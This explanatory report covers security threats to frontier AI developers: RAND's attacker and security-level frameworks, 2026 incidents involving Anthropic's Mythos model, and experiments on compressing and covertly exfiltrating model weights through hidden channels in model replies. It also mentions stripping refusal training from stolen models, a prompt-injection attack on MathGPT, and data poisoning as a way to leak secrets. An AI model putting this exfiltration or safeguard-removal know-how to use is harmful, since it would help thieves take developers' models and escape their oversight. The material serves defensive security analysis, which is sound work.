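# State-linked and criminal threats to companies that hold strategic AI technology, and the gaps in international rules

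## What AI companies hold that others want

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Anyone can use many of their products, but the companies guard the trained models, methods, research results and computing facilities behind them. Governments increasingly regard these assets, collectively called *strategic AI technology*, as a source of national power. Foreign intelligence services, competitors, criminals, unhappy employees and a few violent opponents of AI all have reasons to steal, copy or destroy them. No treaty deals specifically with strategic AI technology, although general rules of international law apply to parts of it. Judging the situation requires asking how real the threat is, which international rules apply, and what actually protects a company.

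### Model weights

During training, software adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model gives good answers. These numbers, called *model weights*, make up the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power. The report focuses on *frontier models*, which it defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time.

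Model weights are data. In "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a finished model as "a large file on a computer". This is the main difference from most industrial secrets. Someone who copies the weights has the finished model, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to learn how to cast the turbine blades, which can take decades. Training a frontier model costs its developer an enormous sum, which rises with each generation, but copying it costs about as much as moving any other file of that size.

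The loss is also permanent. A company can change a leaked password, close a hijacked account or repair a software flaw, but it can't recall a stolen file. The thief can sell the file or publish it for anyone to download.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The stolen model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can weaken that tendency with some further training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The thief may therefore end up with a model the developer would never have sold to anybody, such as one that helps freely with cyberattacks.

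Two things make a stolen model less useful than it might seem. The first is the hardware needed to run it. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. AI chips commonly have between 80 and 300 gigabytes of fast memory, so a single running copy would need four to thirteen chips, before counting the memory for the work in progress. A well-funded criminal group could get that many. Running thousands of copies at once, as a government might want to for research or hacking, takes a data centre.

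A stolen model also loses commercial value as newer models replace it. Axios reported on Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 24 June the company had already finished training a successor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). A competitor who steals a model to sell its services gains an advantage for a few months. Age matters less to a thief who wants the model for attacks, because a model that could write working attack software in April can still do so in December, even if defenders have fixed the easiest flaws by then.

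Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that an attacker who steals a model's weights could also extract the developer's technical secrets from them if the developer trained the model on internal documents or let it keep learning while in use.

### Know-how, data, access and buildings

Those technical secrets are an asset in their own right. An *algorithmic insight* is unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. It helps a thief train later models, whereas stolen weights provide only one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such knowledge is hard to protect because it has no single location. Pieces of it sit in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it.

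According to RAND, a leak could erode a technological lead and in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. Better methods can also get the same result from less computing power, so a country short of advanced chips can use them as a partial substitute.

Much of this knowledge also moves without any crime. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people change jobs between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them. His list of things to protect also includes code, product plans, customer data and customer identities. An ordinary extortionist would look for the customer information, and an intelligence service might want to know who asks a model about what.

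Training data is expensive because people have to collect, clean and label it. PromptRiskDB's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, a reference entry on attack techniques, lists it as a target for that reason. A rival who steals the data saves that cost and also learns what the developer thought was worth teaching. *Distillation*, which means training a model on the answers a stronger model gives to paying customers, is a cheaper way to get something similar.

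Access to a restricted model can be valuable even without the weights, although the company can revoke that access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, says it has the skills of an advanced security researcher. Opus 4.6, the company's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) in open-source software. Mythos Preview found far more and could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Unauthorised users soon gained access to it through a third-party contractor, according to *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

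Unlike the other assets in this section, computing facilities can't be carried off. Attackers may target them to steal the model weights stored there, hijack their computing capacity, or damage them. An adversary that can't catch up with the leader may damage its facilities to slow it down.

That leaves unpublished research results, which until recently would have seemed the least of these worries. The most striking example is from December 2026.

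### Two cases from 2026

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and signals intelligence service.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which SecurityWeek ran as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on highly sensitive government systems. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

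The two accounts agree about the speed but differ on whether Mythos got in anywhere, and the official told the AP nothing that matches Warner's "almost all". Neither account is strong evidence, because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, the official is anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The official's narrower account is safer to rely on. The Next Web stresses that the agencies were testing their own defences, and nobody claims that an outsider broke in. Warner raised the exercise to argue for compulsory testing of frontier models before release.

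Even the narrow version explains the government's interest. A tool that finds holes in well-defended networks within hours is useful to both defenders and attackers. The administration's conduct fits this, though it has been somewhat chaotic. The Pentagon moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a supplier, yet by April the NSA was using Mythos, two people told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its latest models, and the company complied by disabling the models for all customers. Governments usually reserve such restrictions for arms and sensitive technology.

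SecurityWeek reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration, saying Anthropic's Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, a capable adversary would have gained less by stealing Mythos than the government's reaction implies. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, rated Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

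The December case concerns encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day solve the mathematical problems that protect much of today's data. The agency also cited a newer reason for urgency, that AI companies had disclosed to the government "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA wrote that these discoveries and quantum computing together amount to a "significant threat".

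The NSA and two other federal cyber offices issued a calmer-sounding joint statement the same day. It says that the advances do not present an "immediate and widespread threat" and names cybercriminals and hostile states as the ones to worry about. The two statements are compatible if the danger is still some way off, but outsiders can't check because neither names the affected systems. The accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several widely used encryption methods but, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out, does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare".

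Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

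*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government that they had not cracked encryption but now plausibly could, given enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to make progress. VandeHei's account of this fear relies on unnamed sources, and he reports no theft or attempted theft.

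Officials would still have reason to worry. According to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. A working method of attack would let them read it without waiting for a quantum computer. The method could also be easier to steal than model weights, because a mathematical idea fits in a few pages.

Secrecy offers only limited protection here, however. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third research group could too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A theft would then mostly save a rival time, and the value of that time depends on how fast everyone else changes their encryption. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, whereas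 the federal deadlines that Matishak and Martin describe run to 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, and to 2035 for the rest. New encryption will not protect information that somebody has already intercepted.

### Who might attack, and why

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from the security company Irregular, describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to well-resourced state operations. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND report. RAND ranks the attackers by capability, but it also helps to sort them by what they want and how close they are to a government.

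| Attacker | Tie to a government | Usual motive | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or military service | Part of the state | National power, or denying it to a rival | Weights, insights, unpublished research; facilities in a conflict |
| Contractor or hired hacker | Works for the state | Pay, sometimes patriotism | Whatever the client asks for |
| State-tolerated company | Acts for itself; officials protect it or look away | Catching up with competitors | Insights, training data, a stronger model's answers |
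| Criminal group | None, or a host state that leaves it alone | Money | Customer data, access to restricted models, anything that can serve for extortion |
| Leaker | Usually none | Conviction or grievance | Documents, code, possibly weights |
| Violent individual | Usually none | Fear or hatred of AI and the people who build it | Buildings and staff |

The first three rows are *state-linked actors*, meaning government bodies and anyone who works for them, with them or under their protection. The rest are normally *non-state actors*, who act without a government's direction. One person can fit more than one row. For example, an engineer who copies files before leaving for a job abroad is an *insider*, someone who misuses legitimate access, and he needs no hacking skill. He may be acting for himself, his next employer or a government behind that employer, and the copying looks the same in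 each case. Working out who was responsible, and whether a state must answer for it, is called *attribution*, and it is often the hardest part of an investigation.

Motive also affects whether the victim finds out about a theft. An extortionist has to make contact to get paid, and a leaker wants readers. An intelligence service that has copied a model's weights gains most by keeping quiet, so the thefts that governments worry about most are also the least likely to appear in public records.

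## What threat models say about attackers and routes

If the most serious thefts are the least likely to become public, counting known cases won't show how large the danger is. Security specialists instead use a *threat model*, an estimate of who might attack, which routes they could take and how often each route would work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) presents one for frontier AI companies, and a 2026 RAND report by a partly different team extends it to algorithmic insights. Both reports assess what attackers can do but don't estimate how many will try.

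### Finding the routes

The 2024 team interviewed 32 people, or 31 according to the report's conclusion. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

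The team used all this to compile a list of *attack vectors*, meaning distinct possible routes to the weights. It normally listed a route only if there was a documented case of its successful use against a real digital system. The team made two exceptions. It included several attacks on AI software that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely. It also included a few techniques of intelligence services because several experts testified that cases existed, although none were public.

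The list came to 38 routes in nine categories. Almost all the victims in the examples below are outside the AI industry.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers got into the password manager LastPass through a media program on an employee's own computer; its maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier |
| Misusing someone's login details | 4 | An intruder entered Uber's systems in 2022 with deceptive messages aimed at staff |
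| Breaking the system that controls access | 4 | The SolarWinds hackers forged the digital passes that admit users to Microsoft's cloud |
| Going around that system | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick with security plans in the street |
| Attacking AI software or the model | 5 | Someone typed specially worded questions into the maths application MathGPT and made it run code that exposed its internal settings |
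| Reaching isolated networks or picking up stray signals | 3 | The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy |
| Physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank in London |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attackers reached the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation contractor |
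| Human intelligence | 5 | The FBI agent Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow |

Attackers usually combine routes. The Uber intruder, for instance, used the stolen login to reach a security tool and then ran code on more machines. A company that thoroughly blocks eight of the nine categories can still lose its weights through the ninth. Some routes are also cheap. For $180, an attacker can buy a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives them remote control of any computer the victim connects it to.

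### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. It calls these classes *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, and treats them as thresholds on a continuum. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers, or better ones attacking at random |
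| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
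| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5: top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state powers | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

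OC3 is unusual in grouping a ten-person gang with a single unhappy employee. RAND puts them in the same class because it judges that defending against either takes about the same investment, even though the defences only partly overlap.

The same government can also appear in two rows, because RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. An AI company therefore needs to know how high a priority it is for a hostile state, which is hard to find out.

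The budgets cover only the operation itself. A zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the market, but an intelligence service that already has one can reuse it for very little. The service may also have the zero-day for a long time. Earlier RAND research found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outsider detecting it.

Some published figures support the idea that states work on this scale. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents reported by the *Washington Post*. An FBI director has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The second figure is rougher, and neither is much help in estimating how many hackers could mount an OC5 operation.

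### Estimated chances of success

The experts scored the chance of success of each route for each class of attacker, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) in equal steps. The table shows some of these scores as percentages, comparing OC3, the class that includes criminal groups, with a leading state's top-priority operation.

| Route | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | Over 80% | Over 80% |
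| Bribing or persuading an insider | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less protected copy of the data | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Entering a network with no internet connection | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Getting a planted candidate hired | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | Up to 20% | 40–60% |
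| Distillation | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover of a facility | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

Criminal groups are nearly as capable as states at everyday methods. They can trick staff about as reliably, and they have a good chance of succeeding with a bribe. States have a larger advantage when an attack requires patience or protection from the law. Few criminal groups would train someone for years in the hope that a particular company hires them, but the experts gave a leading state a better than 80% chance of placing such a person. The full table contains nine routes on which the three weaker classes of attacker all get the lowest score and states score higher, although the number given in the report's text is eight.

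Each score in the OC3 column reflects the ability of whichever member of the class is best at that attack. Where that member is an employee with access to the systems, the score overstates a criminal gang's ability.

RAND's percentages are experts' estimates for an average technology company with only basic protection, so they do not describe Google or Anthropic. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole plan works about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Repetition raises the odds. An attack with a 30 per cent chance will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83 per cent of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a company that notices the first will prepare for the second. Nobody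 can simply multiply the scores to get an overall probability of theft.

The score also depends on how willing an attacker is to act. A powerful army could easily overrun an office building, so the low figure for a military takeover presumably reflects the retaliation that would follow.

### The matching levels of defence

For each class of attacker, RAND defines a *security level*, SL1 to SL5:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs (OC1).
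- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2).
- SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5).

The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

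The feasibility scores helped the team decide which level each protective measure belongs to. A measure against one route belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that route. Planted job candidates, for example, score 1 for attackers up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so a defence aimed specifically at them belongs in SL4. The team then adjusted the results with the experts over several rounds, partly because defences interact and some back up others.

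Insiders first appear in OC3, so a company at SL2 has planned for professional hackers but made no particular plans for threats from its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but their views on the higher levels diverged completely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Companies could save a great deal of money and inconvenience by stopping at SL3 if the first group is right, but if the second is right, trying to stop OC5 operations is the wrong goal to spend money on.

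### From a file to know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026, keeps the five classes of attacker and adds five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5. These have the same definitions as SL1 to SL5, the levels for weights, and each builds on the corresponding SL. A company that thinks thieves mainly want the weights can aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

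Stolen methods take more work to use than a stolen model. RAND gives the example of training models on human feedback, a technique that made chatbots far more useful. Someone who had stolen the idea before its inventors published it would not have had a working model, but with the computing power and the engineers, they could have improved every later model they trained. A thief without those resources might still sell the idea to someone who has them.

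The new list has 44 routes in the same nine categories. According to RAND, 38 come from the earlier report and six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- *elicitation*, which means drawing secrets out of people in apparently innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

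The two lists don't match exactly. The 2026 list omits distillation, for example, and lists seduction separately. Overall, though, the four categories of ordinary digital break-in fell from 15 routes to 10, while the three that cover surveillance and network access, physical access, and human intelligence grew from 15 to 25.

Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than algorithmic insights, largely because of their size. Moving a frontier model's weights takes time and creates traffic that defenders can notice. A hidden channel that leaks a thousand bytes a second would need about 32 years to carry one terabyte out of a building, but only a few seconds for a page of notes. In the 2024 report, listening to a computer's stray signals mattered mostly as a way to steal a password or key, though the same technique can capture an entire algorithmic insight.

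Methods are also harder to protect than weights because more people have to know them. A company can keep its weights on a few servers where staff can use but not copy them. But the researchers who develop a method have to know it, and engineers often do too. Competitors can also work out some methods from the finished product, without stealing anything.

The most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Participants in the study said that something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. To protect such ideas, companies have to rely mainly on *compartmentalisation*, dividing research so that few people know all of it.

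The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes rely on the company's mistakes, so they require little skill. Attackers can also obtain information just by looking. RAND cites experiments, published by the Ponemon Institute in 2016, in which friendly hackers tried to obtain sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. Companies' own AI tools add a newer risk, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secret method to a member of another.

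### When a researcher leaves

Suppose a senior researcher resigns to join a competitor. Under the 2024 framework she is an insider and therefore belongs to OC3, although she works alone and has no hacking budget. To steal the weights she would have to get a very large file out of the company. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and the company logs access to them, and at SL3 most authorised staff can use them only through software that hinders copying. She is mainly a danger before she leaves, because once the company closes her accounts she is roughly like any other outsider, except that she knows how the defences work.

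Under the 2026 framework, closing a researcher's accounts when she leaves for a competitor solves only part of the problem, because she still remembers what she learned. She may not realise which parts are secret, and RAND points out that researchers often can't tell protected knowledge from what they are free to publish. Her new colleagues could learn something valuable from an ordinary technical discussion, without hacking and perhaps without bad intentions. A competitor also has the chips and engineers to use it.

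The company can hold an exit interview and remind her of her confidentiality agreement, which are ISL2 measures, but she will still know what she learned there. Compartmentalisation would have limited what she knew, but the company would have needed to introduce it years before she resigned. It also hinders research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

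A single security rating for a company can therefore mislead, because the company might be well protected against her copying its latest model but almost unprotected against her explaining how to train the next one.

### How far to trust the estimates

The scores are less exact than they look. RAND describes each as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong, so an undisputed score may rest on very few opinions. The table also gives no range around any score, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. For example, their views on working out a model's weights from its answers ran from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", but the table shows only a middling score for a leading state.

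Experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and least about spies, physical intrusion, supply chains and the strongest states, where companies also have the least direct experience. Their views seem to depend partly on professional background. In the 2026 study, participants from the intelligence world mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, whereas some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because people with the relevant experience often aren't allowed to describe it.

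The 2026 study had only 20 participants, one of whom the report lists as an expert in AI research. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score seems to mean that many participants thought an attack was possible, rather than that it was likely to succeed, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

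Some contributors also have a stake in the findings. Nearly half of the interviewees in 2024 came from AI companies, and one of the six authors was the chief executive of Irregular, a security company that benefits if its customers take the threat seriously. AI companies might prefer a lower estimate of the threat to avoid expense, or a higher one to justify secrecy, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run.

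Past attacks on banks, retailers and government offices are better evidence for some routes than for others. Staff at an AI company open deceptive emails much as staff at Uber do, so past attacks should be a good guide to that route, but they are much weaker evidence about extracting a model through its answers. RAND's team looked for attacks that had worked, so its list doesn't show how many similar attempts failed and can make attacks seem more likely to succeed than they are. RAND stresses the opposite error, because national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody knows which of these two distortions is larger.

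RAND acknowledges that its scales cover theft of the weights but not sabotage or harmful use of a model through its normal interface, and that they mostly assume a foreign thief. A company would have a much harder time if its own government were willing to use force against it. RAND does not present the levels as a formal standard or specify which one a company needs. The 2026 report also leaves that decision to companies, and it does not try to measure the damage that a particular theft would cause.

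The biggest weakness of the 2024 scores is now probably their age. RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and expand the appendix on attacks. RAND had judged seven routes likely to change very quickly: the five that target AI systems, plus tricking staff and guessing passwords. It also suspected that AI would soon help attackers write deceptive messages tailored to one person.

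Large stocks of zero-days were not among the seven. RAND regarded them as mainly a state capability and explained that defending against someone with 50 unknown flaws is very different from defending against someone with two. Since then, Anthropic's public model Opus 4.6 has found hundreds of such flaws in open-source software. A flaw still has to be turned into a working attack on a particular company, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Even so, the estimate of 20 to 40 per cent now looks too low for a well-funded criminal group.

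The 2026 report leaves the attacker definitions unchanged. OC2 is still one capable person with several weeks and $10,000, but that money now buys much more skilled help from AI. Because RAND defines attackers by their people, time and money, cheaper hacking makes every class more dangerous without moving any attacker to a higher class. A company that meets the 2024 benchmark for SL2 may no longer be able to stop the OC2 attackers that the benchmark was meant to stop.

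## What experiments and security tests show

RAND's scores are expert opinion. Measurements are scarcer, but researchers have tested how quickly a thief could move a model's weights out of a data centre and whether outsiders can get into a frontier AI company's systems.

### Shrinking a model to steal it

A model's size gives it some protection against theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked how far a thief could shrink a large language model (LLM) before sending it.

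Companies compress their models, often to a half or a quarter of the original size, to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further because customers need the compressed model to work well and quickly. A thief can compress a model more heavily to transfer it, even if this damages it badly, and then repair it afterward with some extra training.

The team's method replaces groups of weights with references to a short list of typical patterns, which shrinks the file to little more than the references. They tried it on two small open models from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. After the repair training, the team tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

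| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Exam score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 22.0 |

In the main result, the model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At that size, a leading conventional method left the same model scoring no better than chance. Repairing the compressed model took extra training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used to train the model. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair, so the ability came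 from the "stolen" weights, not the extra training.

The exam score makes the compressed model look slightly better than it is. On ordinary web text, the original model's uncertainty about the next token was about the same as in a choice among 27 equally likely options, compared with 40 for the version at 1.15 bits.

The larger model did worse. Compressed to 1.5 bits per weight, it scored below the uncompressed small model, so a thief would have been no worse off taking the small one. But the larger model got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

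Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They based that estimate only on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. They lacked the computing resources to fully evaluate the compressed Llama models, so 160-fold compression has not been demonstrated. Even the 14-fold figure comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than one with a trillion weights.

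### How long the transfer would take

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes (16 bits), takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection.

| Outbound speed | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | Under 3 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days |

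At 100 megabits a second, a speed many homes have, compression hardly matters, because a company that doesn't notice its most valuable file being copied out over a weekend may also miss a transfer that takes as long as a lunch break. Compression matters much more if the company has capped outbound traffic, because it cuts the time the company has to detect the theft from half a year to less than two weeks (13 days if the compression is 14-fold instead of 16-fold).

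The speedup from compression depends on the file's original size. The paper measures compression against two bytes per weight, but a company that runs its model at one byte per weight has already halved the file. Stealing that file uncompressed would take 93 days at the capped speed. If the thief can still compress it to the same final size, the theft takes 12 days as before, which is only 8 times faster.

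Brown and colleagues also modelled a more awkward theft, in which defenders inspect all outgoing traffic. The attacker has already broken into the server and found the weights unencrypted, and hides them in the model's replies to accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each user receives in a day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The team based its estimates on a model like GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion weights. They allowed the attacker up to 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each reply, and assumed 32-fold compression. Those assumptions give the following times:

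| What an average user receives each day | Hidden channel | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 56 kilobits a second | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 2.8 megabits a second | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus half an hour of speech | 56 megabits a second | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

The type of product matters more here than compression. A text-only product gives the attacker a channel about as fast as a dial-up modem, and adding speech makes it a thousand times faster. According to the paper's summary, compression can cut a theft from months to days, which fits the middle row. The assumption of 32-fold compression is also optimistic for the thief, since the small model already lost 8 points at 28-fold.

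The most important number in the model may be the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues assumed 0.1 per cent, a figure they describe as highly dependent on the situation. At that rate, a company would have less than a one-in-three chance of noticing an intruder in a whole year. At the same rate, a thief copying the trillion-weight model at 1 megabit a second would succeed 83 per cent of the time without compression and 99 per cent with it. If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent, those figures fall to 16 and 89 per cent. At 5 per cent, the theft almost never works without compression, but a thief who uses it still succeeds slightly more than half the time.

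So compression helps the thief most against a fairly watchful company. But these figures don't account for the computing work needed to compress a huge model on the victim's own machines, which defenders might notice. They also don't account for the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to spot.

### Three defences

The same team tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. One was further training that discourages regular patterns in a model's weights, meant to make them harder to compress. The compressed weights were only 3 to 10 per cent larger, and the results were noisy. At best, the 12-day theft would take about 13 days.

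Another defence was a *moving target*, in which the defender keeps rewriting the weights in different but mathematically equivalent forms. The model gives the same answers, but pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Shlegeris, who proposed the idea in 2023, also proposed getting round it by converting every piece back to a standard form. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer of a model and got the layer working inside a smaller model after a few dozen steps of training. Rebuilding a whole model without such help proved much harder. A thief may therefore still need a good deal of effort to overcome the defence, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

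The team was most enthusiastic about *forensic watermarks*, hidden signatures in the weights that record when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip. The signature remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the team did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The training was also light compared with the theft in the same paper, where repairing the small model took about 800 times as many tokens. Nor does this test show whether a watermark survives heavy compression.

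A watermark helps with attribution after a model is stolen but doesn't prevent the theft, and the owner must obtain the stolen weights to check for it. It could work well against a criminal who publishes or sells the model, but not against an intelligence service that keeps its copy on its own servers.

### Breaking into the companies

All of this assumes the thief has already reached the weights. Outside researchers have recently tested the earlier stages of an attack at Anthropic and OpenAI.

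Cathedral, a start-up that builds AI tools for military cybersecurity, told Anthropic in October 2026 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents used flaws in business software made by other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace chat messages on Slack. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws.

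Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including ones that held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours therefore cover only the successful search.

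The most detailed account of the dispute is the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has found no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

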